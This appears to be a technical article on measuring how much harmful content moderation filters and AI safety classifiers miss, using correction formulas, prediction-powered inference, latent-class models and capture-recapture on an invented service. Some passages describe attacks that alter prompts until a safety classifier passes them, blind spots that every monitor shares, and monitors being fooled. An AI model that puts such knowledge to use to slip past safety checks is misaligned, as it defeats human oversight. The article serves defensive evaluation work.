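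Pinterest publishes only differences in error rates, but these still put limits on the absolute rates. Some labellers in area A had a false positive rate 2.7 points below the single reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate on that gold set must have been at least 2.7%. At that rate, a labeller would wrongly mark about 270,000 of the invented service's harmless items. The rate on ordinary traffic is presumably much lower, because most posts are easy to judge and Pinterest fills its gold sets with rare content and borderline cases. An auditor therefore cannot use r and f from a gold set in the Rogan–Gladen formula. Dobi and colleagues instead estimate them from human checks on a random part of the daily sample, and weight those checks by views in case the labeller makes more mistakes on widely seen content.

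Majority votes help most when labellers make different mistakes. If three labellers with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1% erred independently, their majority would have a sensitivity of 97% and a false positive rate of 0.0003%, and the invented service would count about 3,900 misses. Real reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same items. In Tian and colleagues' tests, one model's sensitivity was 22.6 points above the single reviewer's, so the reviewer caught at most about 77% of the harmful items. For any single-reviewer sensitivity between 60% and 77%, a majority vote of three independent reviewers would add five to ten points, but the actual gain was four points.

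*Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes CLARA, a Meta system that uses items with several reviews to estimate how often each reviewer errs, each item's true label, and how common each label is overall. CLARA requests another review only when its confidence in an item's label is too low. In production, this saved up to 20% of reviews compared with majority voting. However, the published accuracy curve comes from simulated true labels and simulated mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues also note that reviewers' mistakes often correlate with the item's difficulty, which the deployed version did not fully model.

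### Mislabelled test sets

Mislabelled items also distort tests of AI safety classifiers. If a labeller wrongly marks a harmless prompt as harmful and the classifier correctly passes it, the test records a miss. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that a small open safety classifier's miss rate on English test data fell from 9.5% to 3.1% after the developers corrected the mislabelled items.

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers rechecked every response on which an automated evaluator and a human labeller had disagreed about whether an attack on a model had succeeded. The reviewers did not know either verdict. They found that 16 of the evaluator's 74 apparent misses were the human labeller's mistakes, and that 2 of its 10 apparent false alarms were successful attacks. But rechecking disagreements alone can only improve the evaluator's score, because successful attacks that both the evaluator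 and the first labeller missed are still labelled harmless.

### Disagreements that no correction removes

The error rates r and f are meaningful only if each item has a correct label. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to language models that grade other models' answers. They state this assumption explicitly, as the condition that people either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements.

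Suppose the invented service bans "degrading" remarks, and the items it passed include 2,000 crude jokes about politicians that nobody has counted as misses. If the policy team decides the ban covers these jokes, the service has 6,000 misses and a recall of 50%. Otherwise, it still has 4,000 misses and a recall of 60%. Two reviewers who read the rule differently can each apply it perfectly, so there is no labelling error to correct.

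When Pinterest changes a policy, its specialists relabel the existing gold set under the new rules, and the company compares the two sets of labels before it evaluates any reviewer or model against the new ones. Without that comparison, a change in the rules could be mistaken for a change in the filter. Errors can also be hard to separate from questions of definition. Dobi and colleagues report that the items their model wrongly marks as harmful are rarely benign and mostly fall close to the policy line.

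### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

A language model can label all of a service's passed items, whereas people can label only a small part of them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way of combining the two without estimating r and f. People label a random subset of the items that the model has labelled, and the auditor subtracts the model's average error on that subset from its overall result:

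estimate = model's rate on all items − average of (model label − human label) on the subset

If the model has the error rates used above, it marks 13,588 of the invented service's passed items as harmful. In a random subset of 240,000 passed items, it marks about 326, while people find 96. The excess of 230 scales up to about 9,600 across all passed items, and subtracting that from 13,588 leaves about 4,000, which is the correct number. The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, as long as the human labels are right and the subset is random.

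A bad model, though, can make the estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a factor λ that sets how much weight the model's labels receive. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only human labels, and at λ = 1 it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. For the model above, the best λ is about 0.26.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Their variance formulas give how many human labels the invented service would need for a 20% margin if a model with r = 0.9 labelled every item the service passed.

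| Method | Model with f = 0.1% | Model with f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | about 770,000 | about 100,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | about 620,000 | about 84,000 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | about 180,000 | about 71,000 |

With f = 0.1%, only PPI++ saves any human labels, and it saves just a quarter of them. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its value makes all three methods worthwhile. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two kinds of data to estimate the failure rate and the model's error rates together, by constrained maximum likelihood.

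The auditor can save more by using the model's verdicts to divide the items into strata. With Neyman allocation, about 28,000 human labels would nominally be enough. But about 26,000 of them would go to items the model had cleared, and people could expect to find only one harmful item among them, so the result would be as erratic as those of the small stratified audits described earlier.

These methods are trustworthy because the items for human review are chosen at random. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests this with several models labelling the items and auditors adapting their checks as results come in. The researchers made all the models fail together on about 8% of the items. The confidence intervals stayed valid because their validity depends on the randomised human checks, not on the models' accuracy. A service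 that used appeals or user reports as its human labels would lose this protection.

### What must stay the same for a correction to carry over

Human labels are expensive, so a service may want to measure a labeller's errors once and reuse the correction every month. Wu and Resnick (2024) explain what this requires in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*. In the calibration step, people label a sample from a base dataset to show how a classifier's scores relate to the truth. In the extrapolation step, the auditor applies the classifier to new data and assumes part of this relationship is unchanged.

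One possible assumption is that the proportions of harmful and harmless items may change, but the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. For a labeller that answers only yes or no, this means that r and f stay constant, as Rogan–Gladen requires. The other possible assumption is that an item with a given score is as likely to be harmful as it was before.

If the number of misses at the invented service doubles to 8,000 the next month while r and f stay the same, the labeller marks 17,184 of the passed items, and the Rogan–Gladen correction correctly gives 8,000. An auditor who makes the second assumption would apply last month's share of marked items that were harmful, 26%, to the new total and estimate about 5,000 misses.

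Wu and Resnick ran the same comparison on simulated data. They generated a base dataset with 20% positive items and a new one with 60%, keeping the spread of scores within each class constant. With a weak classifier, the first assumption gave an estimate of 60.5%, and the second gave 23.9%. The 95% interval around the second estimate was only 22.6% to 25.7%, so an auditor could not have spotted the error from the output. With a strong classifier, the second assumption still gave too low an estimate, 52.6%. But the first assumption is not always safer, because on data built to satisfy the second, it gave 98.0% with a weak classifier when the true figure was 33.4%.

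Unlabelled data often cannot show which assumption holds. The invented labeller would also mark 17,184 items if the number of misses had stayed at 4,000 and f had risen from 0.1% to 0.136%, perhaps because it mislabelled items containing a new slang term. The correction would again return 8,000, and the service would report that its misses had doubled when the number had not changed.

According to Lee and colleagues, an advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it still works when the target class becomes more or less common, whereas prediction-powered inference needs human labels from the data under study. This advantage depends on r and f staying constant. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with models that graded other models' answers to exam questions. The measure of grading quality was r − f, which is 1 for a perfect grader and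 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 when it judged answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Applying the same correction to both models could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

Fiedler recommends checking r − f before trusting a correction, but this check is not enough when harm is rare. Small changes in f still make the estimate unreliable for the hypothetical labeller, even though its r − f is a high 0.9.

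### Monitoring for drift

Error rates change because the content changes or because the labelling system does. Pinterest monitors the two causes separately, according to Tian and colleagues. It tests its labelling model on the newest gold items to see whether the model is failing on new kinds of content. It also reruns the same model and prompt on a fixed gold set, where a change in score points to a technical fault.

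Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, propose an alarm that needs no new labels while it runs. They train small statistical models, called probes, to estimate from a safety classifier's internal state the chance that its verdict is wrong. One probe covers "safe" verdicts and another "unsafe" ones. The alarm goes off if the estimated errors rise and stay above their usual level.

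In tests on Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, Sandoval and Topcu gradually mixed a new category of harm into ordinary traffic. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of the traffic. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no new category. The alarm suits a sudden, heavy campaign better than the harm in the invented service, where all harmful items together make up 0.1% of traffic. In two longer tests, a fourth or fifth campaign raised no alarm because the system's baseline for normal traffic already included the earlier ones.

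The method needs no labels during monitoring, but its probes learn from examples that another language model, GPT-5 Nano, has labelled according to the service's policy. Those labels differ from human ones on 7% to 8% of the items. The alarm also needs a period of traffic known to be free of drift, and Sandoval and Topcu tested it only on simulated drift.

### Guarantees on missed detections

Other methods set a ceiling on the miss rate in advance. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, choose the threshold at which a monitor interrupts a language model's output. They take n unsafe examples and pick the most permissive threshold at which the monitor misses k of them, where

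(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

and ε is the highest acceptable miss rate. The miss rate on new outputs then stays at or below ε on average over possible sets of examples. A stricter version keeps it below ε with a chosen probability. To guarantee 1%, the service needs at least 99 unsafe examples, and the monitor must catch every one of them.

The guarantee requires the unsafe examples to come from the same distribution as the unsafe outputs in deployment. Schirmer and colleagues tested the ceiling on misses only on mathematics problems, where "unsafe" meant a wrong final answer. The ceiling held, but setting it low caused many false alarms. Their experiments on harmful conversations controlled false alarms instead, so they do not show whether a ceiling on misses would hold for harmful content.

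Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, bound the miss rate of a general-purpose language model used as a filter. They search for a system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model what to block, and accept one only if an upper confidence bound on its share of missed attacks is below the chosen limit. They compute the bound from labelled attacks set aside for this purpose. In their tests on prompt injection, where attackers try to override a model's instructions, the miss rate of every accepted prompt stayed within its limit on fresh examples.

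A strict limit can cause a filter to block many harmless inputs. With GPT-4o mini as the filter and a limit of 10%, one accepted prompt missed 2% of the attacks in a public test set but blocked 42% of the harmless inputs. At that rate, the invented service would block about 4.2 million harmless items a month. With a limit of 30%, the selected prompt missed 20% of attacks and blocked 14% of harmless inputs.

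Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the attacks, the users or the model can invalidate the guarantee, and that the guarantee does not cover attackers who keep trying until something gets through. Their labelled attacks came from public datasets and generated examples, so the bound applies to attacks like those. To get a bound for its own traffic, a service would need harmful items drawn at random from that traffic before filtering. If 0.1% of the traffic were harmful, finding the 99 harmful examples needed for a 1% ceiling would take about 99,000 correct human labels.

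## Agreement and disagreement among several classifiers

Human labels are the main cost of every audit described so far. Running more classifiers over all of a service's traffic costs far less, and comparing their results reveals some errors even when nobody knows the right answers. If two classifiers classify an item differently, at least one of them is wrong.

Suppose the invented service runs a second classifier over the month's 10,000,000 items. Like the filter, it flags 8,000 items, and 3,000 items are on both lists. The two classifiers disagree on 10,000 items, so they make at least 10,000 errors between them. They actually make 14,000, because both pass the same 2,000 harmful items, and each of those adds two errors but no disagreement. The number of disagreements also doesn't show how many of the errors are misses or which classifier made them. To learn more, the service has to assume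 something about how often both classifiers are wrong about the same item.

### From agreement rates to error rates

Let e1 and e2 be the shares of all items that two classifiers get wrong. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely, the classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate is then

a12 = (1 − e1)(1 − e2) + e1 × e2

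which rearranges to

(1 − 2e1)(1 − 2e2) = 2a12 − 1

This is one equation with two unknowns. Adding a third classifier gives three equations, one for each pair, and three unknowns. If the agreement rates are 0.74 for classifiers 1 and 2, 0.66 for 1 and 3, and 0.62 for 2 and 3, the right-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two equations that involve classifier 1 and dividing by the other gives

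(1 − 2e1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so 1 − 2e1 is 0.8 and e1 is 10%. The same steps give 20% for classifier 2 and 30% for classifier 3.

The square root could also be −0.8, which leads to error rates of 90%, 80% and 70%. Classifiers with these error rates would agree exactly as often as classifiers with error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) resolves the same ambiguity by assuming that most classifiers do better than chance.

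A content filter's overall error rate is a poor measure of how much harmful content it misses. The invented service's filter misclassifies only 0.06% of all items but misses 40% of the harmful ones.

The independence assumption also fails when harm is rare. For example, in a set of ten million items, 10,000 of them harmful, three classifiers might each miss 40% of the harmful items and wrongly flag 0.02% of the harmless ones, with their mistakes independent within each group. Each classifier then makes about 6,000 errors, 4,000 of them on harmful items, and any two miss about 1,600 of the same items by chance. The agreement equation assumes that errors are spread evenly over all ten million items, which would make shared errors very rare, so it gives an estimate of about 4,400 errors per classifier instead of 6,000.

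### Estimating misses and false alarms separately

*Latent-class models* avoid this problem by treating harmful and harmless items separately. "Latent" means that each item's true class is hidden. The model has one unknown for prevalence, p, and two for each classifier: its sensitivity r, which for a filter is its recall, and its false positive rate f. It assumes *conditional independence*, which means that among items of the same true class, one classifier's verdict says nothing about another's. The share of items that classifiers 1 and 2 both flag is then

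p × r1 × r2 + (1 − p) × f1 × f2

and similar expressions give the share of items with every other combination of verdicts. Fitting the model means finding values of p, r and f that reproduce the observed shares.

This is possible only if there are at least as many observed shares as unknowns. K classifiers can produce 2^K combinations of verdicts, but the shares of these combinations add up to 1, so only 2^K − 1 of the shares carry separate information. There are 2K + 1 unknowns.

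| Classifiers | Populations | Unknowns | Separate observed shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 15 |

Two classifiers on one population leave too much undetermined. At the invented service, each list has 8,000 items and the overlap is 3,000. If neither classifier ever flagged a harmless item, those numbers would imply about 21,300 harmful items and a recall of 37.5% for the filter. If only the 3,000 items on both lists were harmful, the filter's recall would be 100%. Both explanations fit the data as well as the truth does, and so does every recall in between. (Capture-recapture narrows the range by having people confirm the flags first and using only the overlap between confirmed lists.)

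If conditional independence holds, adding a third classifier is enough to determine the filter's recall. Suppose the third classifier catches 4,000 of the 10,000 harmful items and wrongly flags 4,000 harmless ones. The second and third classifiers both flag about 2,000 items. They share only about one false alarm, so nearly all of those 2,000 items are harmful and can serve as a sample for testing the filter. The filter flagged 1,200 of them, or 60%, which is its true recall.

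Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that a second population can replace a third classifier. The design comes from medical testing, as Platanios and colleagues note. The two populations must differ in prevalence, but each test must have the same r and f in both. A service could compare two languages or two groups of users, but its filter may well have a different recall in each.

Dawid and Skene published the standard way of fitting a latent-class model in 1979. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (Jung and Lease, 2012) describes the procedure, which is an example of *expectation-maximisation*. It starts with a guess at each item's true class, such as the majority verdict. Treating these guesses as correct, it calculates prevalence and each classifier's error rates. It then uses those rates to revise the guesses, giving more weight to the more reliable classifiers. It repeats these two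 steps until the estimates stop changing appreciably.

Jung and Lease tried this on the labels that ten classifiers from a 2011 competition had given to 16,758 examples. They also tested a simpler method, in which a randomly chosen classifier supplies each item's "true" label and the evaluator averages over many such draws. This method usually did as well as expectation-maximisation, and it did significantly better than majority voting. However, they judged each method by how well its scores correlated with scores based on expert labels, so a method that overstated every classifier's score by 20 points could still have a perfect correlation.

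### Harmful items that every classifier misses

The items that two other classifiers both flag are a fair sample of harmful items only if those classifiers can catch every kind of harm. Suppose that 3,000 of the invented service's 10,000 harmful items use a new slang term that none of the classifiers recognises, and that the filter catches 6,000 of the other 7,000. Every classifier passes the 3,000 slang items, so the latent-class model cannot distinguish them from harmless items and estimates that there are only 7,000 harmful items. The filter therefore appears to miss 1,000 harmful items, or 14%, when it really misses 4,000, or 40%.

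The service cannot discover this mistake by checking how well the model fits. The fit is excellent because the verdicts match what the model predicts for 7,000 harmful items. With a fourth classifier, there are six more observed shares than unknowns, so an analyst can test for conditional independence. This test can reveal that two classifiers often err together, but not that all four miss the same kind of harmful content. Collecting more traffic narrows the confidence interval around the wrong estimate, which makes it look more reliable.

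Shared false alarms can also inflate the filter's estimated recall. Suppose the three classifiers in the earlier example, without the slang, also all flag the same 2,000 harmless posts, perhaps because the posts quote insults to condemn them. The second and third classifiers now agree on 4,000 items, and the filter has flagged 3,200 of those, so its recall appears to be 80% instead of 60%.

A latent-class estimate of a filter's miss rate is more likely to be too low than too high, because classifiers' errors tend to overlap. Some items are hard for any classifier, and developers often train on similar data. The estimate can still be too high if the other classifiers are especially good at catching what the filter misses, because the items they both flag then include too many of its misses.

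### Forty-seven malware detectors

Antivirus researchers have long faced the same problem, because nobody can examine millions of suspicious files by hand. In *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2018) used files from VirusTotal, a service that runs each submitted file through many vendors' detectors. They started with 10.7 million files from 2015 and 62 detectors, then removed detectors that had labelled few files. Two pairs of detectors each came from a single company and probably shared technology, so they also dropped one detector from each pair. This left 9,428,997 files that all 47 remaining detectors had labelled.

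The "naive" estimator treats the majority verdict as the truth and counts how often each detector differs from it. This can be badly wrong even when errors are conditionally independent. At the invented service, without the slang or the shared false alarms, a majority of the three classifiers flags only about 5,000 of the 10,000 harmful items. The filter flags 4,200 of those 5,000, which gives an estimated recall of 84%. The "adjusted" estimator tries to remove this bias by simulating how often a vote among detectors with the naive error rates would be wrong, then correcting the results. For the share of malicious files, the correction has the same form as Rogan–Gladen, with the majority vote as the labeller.

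In the whole dataset, no detector had both a miss rate and a false positive rate below 10%, and eight missed more than half of the malicious files. Kaspersky's detector had an estimated miss rate of 4% and a false positive rate of 19%, while the rates for Symantec's were 21% and 7%. The two estimators gave nearly identical results when all 47 detectors voted.

The results depended heavily on which detectors were included. When Du and colleagues used only four popular detectors, from Kaspersky, McAfee, Microsoft and Symantec, Kaspersky's estimated false positive rate was 5.8%, compared with 18.7% when they used all 47. They treat the figure from all 47 as the truth and advise defenders to use as many detectors as possible. But adding detectors did not always help. Going from ten to twenty lowered the estimated share of malicious files, because five of the added detectors missed between 30%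 and nearly 100% of malware.

Kaspersky's 18.7% can also be read differently, because some of the files that it flagged and most others passed may have been malware. Du and colleagues calculate that a vote among 47 detectors is practically always right, but the calculation assumes that detectors err independently. Removing two products from the same companies does not guarantee independence, since different vendors can also share technology or learn from the same samples. The tests on artificial data do not address the problem either, because Du and colleagues generated those data with independent errors.

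Content moderation would also be a harder task for the method. More than half of the VirusTotal files were malicious, compared with 0.1% of the invented service's items. When harm is rare, small false positive rates matter most, and these were the hardest to estimate in the artificial data. One simulated detector had an actual false positive rate of 0.06%. The naive estimate of that rate was about 146 times too high when only the five weakest detectors voted, but within about 10% when all 47 did.

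### Covariances, logical rules and a few labels

Expectation-maximisation can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best one. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, avoid the repeated guessing. They start from the *covariance* between two classifiers, which measures how much more often both flag an item than they would by coincidence. If each verdict is 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, conditional independence implies that

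covariance of classifiers i and j = p(1 − p) × (r_i − f_i) × (r_j − f_j)

As with agreement rates, each pair of classifiers gives a product of two terms, one for each classifier. Three classifiers are therefore enough to find all the terms up to a common factor that depends on prevalence. The covariance among triples of classifiers then gives the prevalence, and the share of items each classifier flags separates r from f. Jaffe and colleagues call the approach *spectral* because they extract the terms from the leading eigenvector of a matrix. They prove that the error in the estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of unlabelled items. The proof assumes that the classifiers are conditionally independent and that more than half of them are better than chance. A shared blind spot would distort this method's estimates in the same way as Dawid and Skene's.

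Platanios and colleagues combine the agreement among classifiers with logical rules about the categories. Their example is a system that sorts noun phrases into categories. Nothing is both a city and an animal, so if one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it an animal, at least one is wrong. Every cat is an animal, so at least one label is also wrong if a phrase is labeled a cat but not an animal. On four datasets, their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracies.

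Moderation policies have similar rules. If a service bans all threats, its general policy classifier should flag every item that its threat classifier flags. When the two conflict, at least one of them is wrong, and no human label is needed to detect the error. This check can't detect a harmful item that every classifier passes, because their outputs don't conflict.

A small number of human labels can anchor the estimates. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSME (Semi-Supervised Model Evaluation), which uses the classifiers' numerical scores, not just their yes-or-no verdicts. It accounts for classifiers whose scores rise and fall together by modelling all the scores jointly within each class. Labelled items keep their known class, and expectation-maximisation estimates the class of the others.

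In one test, the researchers used seven classifiers that detect toxic online comments. They compared each method's estimates of the classifiers' accuracy with the true values, and the table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | 20 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 5.95 | 2.43 |
| Dawid–Skene | 4.82 | 4.46 |
| SSME | 2.34 | 2.14 |

All methods except "labels alone" also used 1,000 unlabelled comments. SSME helped a great deal with 20 labels but hardly at all with 100. At 100 labels, a plain logistic regression that predicted the labels from the classifiers' scores did slightly better, with an error of 1.90.

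With 20 labels, Dawid–Skene and SSME overestimated the accuracy of the same six of the seven classifiers, though SSME did so by less. For one classifier with a true accuracy of 89.0%, Dawid–Skene estimated 95.9% and SSME estimated 92.3%. The area under the precision–recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds, was harder to estimate than accuracy. SSME's average error on this measure was 10.9 points, compared with 19.3 for labels alone and 26.3 for Dawid–Skene. Shanmugam and colleagues did not report errors in recall itself. On a service where harmful content is rare, a random sample of even 100 labeled items would almost never include a harmful one.

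### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models now do much of the filtering and labelling, so their errors may matter more than those of older classifiers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. The rate was higher for models with the same developer or base architecture, and for more accurate models. Replacing weak models with strong ones can therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining errors more alike.

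Shared errors can limit the accuracy of a majority vote. In a test of Colombian law reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

A filter has only two possible verdicts, so the relevant measure is how often all the models fail on the same item, not which wrong option they choose. In the Colombian test, all the models failed on 1.6% of the questions. If 15 models erred independently, they would all fail on only 0.003% of the questions, even if each was wrong half the time.

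Language models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation would exist even among forecasters who reasoned independently, because a surprising event makes them all wrong in the same direction. The lower human figures suggest that surprise does not fully explain the models' correlation, although those figures come from other studies with other questions.

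None of these three studies measured missed harmful content. The toxicity classifiers that Shanmugam and colleagues tested had an average correlation of 0.81, but that figure compares their outputs, and two good classifiers agree partly because both are right. Still, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that language models often share training data, model families and later training methods, which could plausibly cause them to miss the same content. A service that uses five of them to check its filter should not count their agreement as five separate pieces of evidence.

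Asking one model several times is an even weaker check, because it may make the same mistake each time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore replaces the assumption of independent repeats with a statistical model in which some items are more likely than others to get a positive verdict every time. It also warns that when a model is usually wrong about a question, a majority vote over repeated answers makes the wrong answer more certain. The smallest model it tested accepted 79% of the items it should have rejected.

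### Estimates that do not assume independence

Defenders of classifier comparison reply that a service can choose classifiers that are unlikely to share blind spots. The evidence on language models favours combining different developers and architectures. Using classifiers with different inputs may help more, because one that examines an account's behaviour could catch a threat in slang that no text classifier recognises. But the service can't tell from unlabelled verdicts whether it has chosen well enough.

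Another reply is to include dependence in the statistical model. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does this with terms for how strongly pairs of models' verdicts are associated. This adds unknowns. With one extra unknown for each pair within each class, three classifiers have 13 unknowns and only seven observed shares. At least five classifiers are needed to have as many observed shares as unknowns (31 of each), and even then a unique solution is not certain. In the slang example, a statistical model without dependence already fits the verdicts, so an analyst would see no reason in the data to add a blind spot.

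An analyst can also report a range instead of a single number. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption of conditional independence because language models' errors can depend on one another in any way. Without that assumption, the models' verdicts alone set only loose limits on the amount of harmful content missed, since any number of the items that every model passed could be harmful. The analyst needs outside information about the models' error rates to narrow the range.

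The invented service can get a lower limit by having people check the 13,000 items that the filter or the second classifier flagged. They find 8,000 harmful items, of which the filter had caught 6,000, so its miss rate is at least 25%. An upper limit requires a range for the second classifier's recall. That classifier caught 5,000 harmful items. If its recall is between 40% and 60%, there are between about 8,300 and 12,500 harmful items in total, and the filter's miss rate is between 28% and 52%. This range is valid however much the two classifiers' errors overlap. But the service needs evidence that the limits on the second classifier's recall hold for its own traffic. A recall measured on a public test set could be far too high.

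### Using disagreement to choose what people check

Disagreement between classifiers is more reliable for finding misses than for counting them. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a second classifier as a "canary", an early warning that someone is evading the main one. The main classifier was a version of DeBERTa, a small language model, trained to recognise unsafe prompts. Leong used 49 prompts that an automated attack had altered until DeBERTa scored them as safe. The alarm went off when the two classifiers' scores differed by more than usual for ordinary inputs.

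With Llama Guard as the canary, the alarm went off for 37 of the 49 prompts. With the best canary, a classifier called Text-Moderation, it went off for 46. When Leong instead added random text of the same length to the prompts, the Llama Guard alarm went off for only 6, so the canary was reacting to something more specific than strange text.

These results are encouraging for defence against attacks aimed at one classifier, since changes that fool DeBERTa often fail to fool another model. They don't measure the share of ordinary misses that a canary would catch. The attacker in this test did not try to fool the canary. In a separate test on other models, the attacker also tried to keep the two scores close together, and the defence blocked the attack on 70% of prompts for one pair of models and 30% for another.

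When both models already scored a prompt as harmful, the disagreement alarm went off for 1 of 50. The main classifier would block those prompts anyway, so the missing alarms are not dangerous in themselves. The serious gap is harmful items that both classifiers score low. These raise no alarm because the classifiers agree, and Leong's suggested procedure is then to follow the main classifier and let them through. All 3,000 slang items would pass this way.

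False alarms also limit how useful a canary is when harm is rare. GPT-4o mini, which Leong tested as a canary with a different alarm rule, caught 84% of the 49 prompts and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones. At that rate, the invented service would get about 70,000 false alarms a month, compared with 4,000 misses. People would have to check the alarms before the service could learn much from them.

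The invented service's second classifier is more selective. It flags 5,000 items that the filter passed, and reviewers check them all and find 2,000 misses. An AI company can search stored traffic the same way, as Anthropic has done by re-scanning past traffic with a second model. Estimating the total also requires a random sample of the items that both classifiers passed.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models that judge the behaviour of AI agents. It recommends correcting for a judge's errors only where the calibration data cover the agent being judged, reporting a range for other agents, and auditing a random sample.

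For the invented service, the two-part audit needs about 125,000 human labels to estimate the number of misses to within 20%. Of these, 5,000 are for the items that only the second classifier flagged, and about 120,000 are for the random sample. A simple random sample of everything the filter passed would need 240,000 labels. If both classifiers miss the same slang, the second classifier flags only about 700 of the 4,000 misses, and the audit needs about 200,000 labels. The estimate would still be centred on 4,000 misses, because people would find some of the slang items in the random sample.

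## Capture-recapture estimates from overlapping detection channels

Users report some of the harmful items that a filter catches and some that it misses. If they are equally likely to report both kinds, the share of reported items that the filter also caught is an estimate of the filter's recall. Capture-recapture builds on this idea, using only items that people have confirmed as harmful. The method takes little extra work, because moderators review flags and reports anyway, but it depends on assumptions that content moderation often violates.

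### Two lists and their overlap

The method comes from ecology. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to count fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and to Lincoln, who arrived at it independently in 1930 while counting waterfowl. A biologist catches n₁ fish, tags them and lets them go. A later catch of n₂ fish includes m with tags. If tagged and untagged fish are equally easy to catch, the tagged share of the second catch should be close to the tagged share of the whole population, N:

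m / n₂ = n₁ / N

Solving for N gives the *Lincoln–Petersen estimator*:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In moderation, n₁ is the number of harmful items the filter caught, n₂ is the number users reported, and m is the number on both lists. The filter's recall is n₁ / N, which the first equation sets equal to m / n₂. The calculation therefore treats the reported items as a test set for the filter. Epidemiologists evaluate disease registers the same way. For example, *Hepatitis A surveillance* divides each register's case count by the estimated total to find the share of cases the register captured.

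At the invented service, flagged items stay visible until a moderator decides on them, so users can report them too. Suppose users report 1,000 items that moderators confirm are harmful. If users are equally likely to report caught and missed items, about 600 of the 1,000 will be among the 6,000 that the filter caught. The estimated total is 6,000 × 1,000 / 600 = 10,000, so the filter missed an estimated 4,000 items and its estimated recall is 60%.

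The estimator tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it is infinite when there is none. Chapman's version, published in 1951, reduces this bias:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

The usual estimate of its variance is

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

For the invented service, Chapman's formula gives 9,994 harmful items, with a 95% interval of about 9,520 to 10,470. The margin on the number of misses is about 12%. Capture-recapture is appealing because a random audit needs 240,000 labels even for a margin of 20%.

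When the overlap is small, a single match can change the estimate a lot. Webster and Kemp discuss two lists of 323 and 101 people with only three people in common. Lincoln–Petersen estimates a total of 10,874, and a fourth match would have lowered this to about 8,160. Chapman's formula gives 8,261. Webster and Kemp argue that Chapman's formula often underestimates the total, because it approximates the most probable value, while the average over all plausible values can be much higher. Their estimate is 11,014, with a standard deviation of 7,638.

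The method gives more stable results when both searchers find most of what they are looking for. In one literature review that Webster and Kemp examine, two authors screened about 8,000 papers. One found 177 relevant papers and the other found 265, with 171 in common. Together they found 271, and Webster and Kemp estimate that they missed about four. But if some relevant papers were hard for both authors to recognise, the true number could be much higher.

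### Channels that favour the same content

If the invented service's filter and users both tend to find blatant content, such as open threats, and overlook coded insults, the overlap could be 900 instead of 600. The estimated total would then fall to 6,667, which implies 667 misses instead of 4,000. In every row of the table below, the filter has caught 6,000 of 10,000 harmful items and users have reported 1,000.

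| Items on both lists | Reported items the filter missed | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 600 | 400 | 4,000 | 60% |
| 700 | 300 | 2,571 | 70% |
| 900 | 100 | 667 | 90% |

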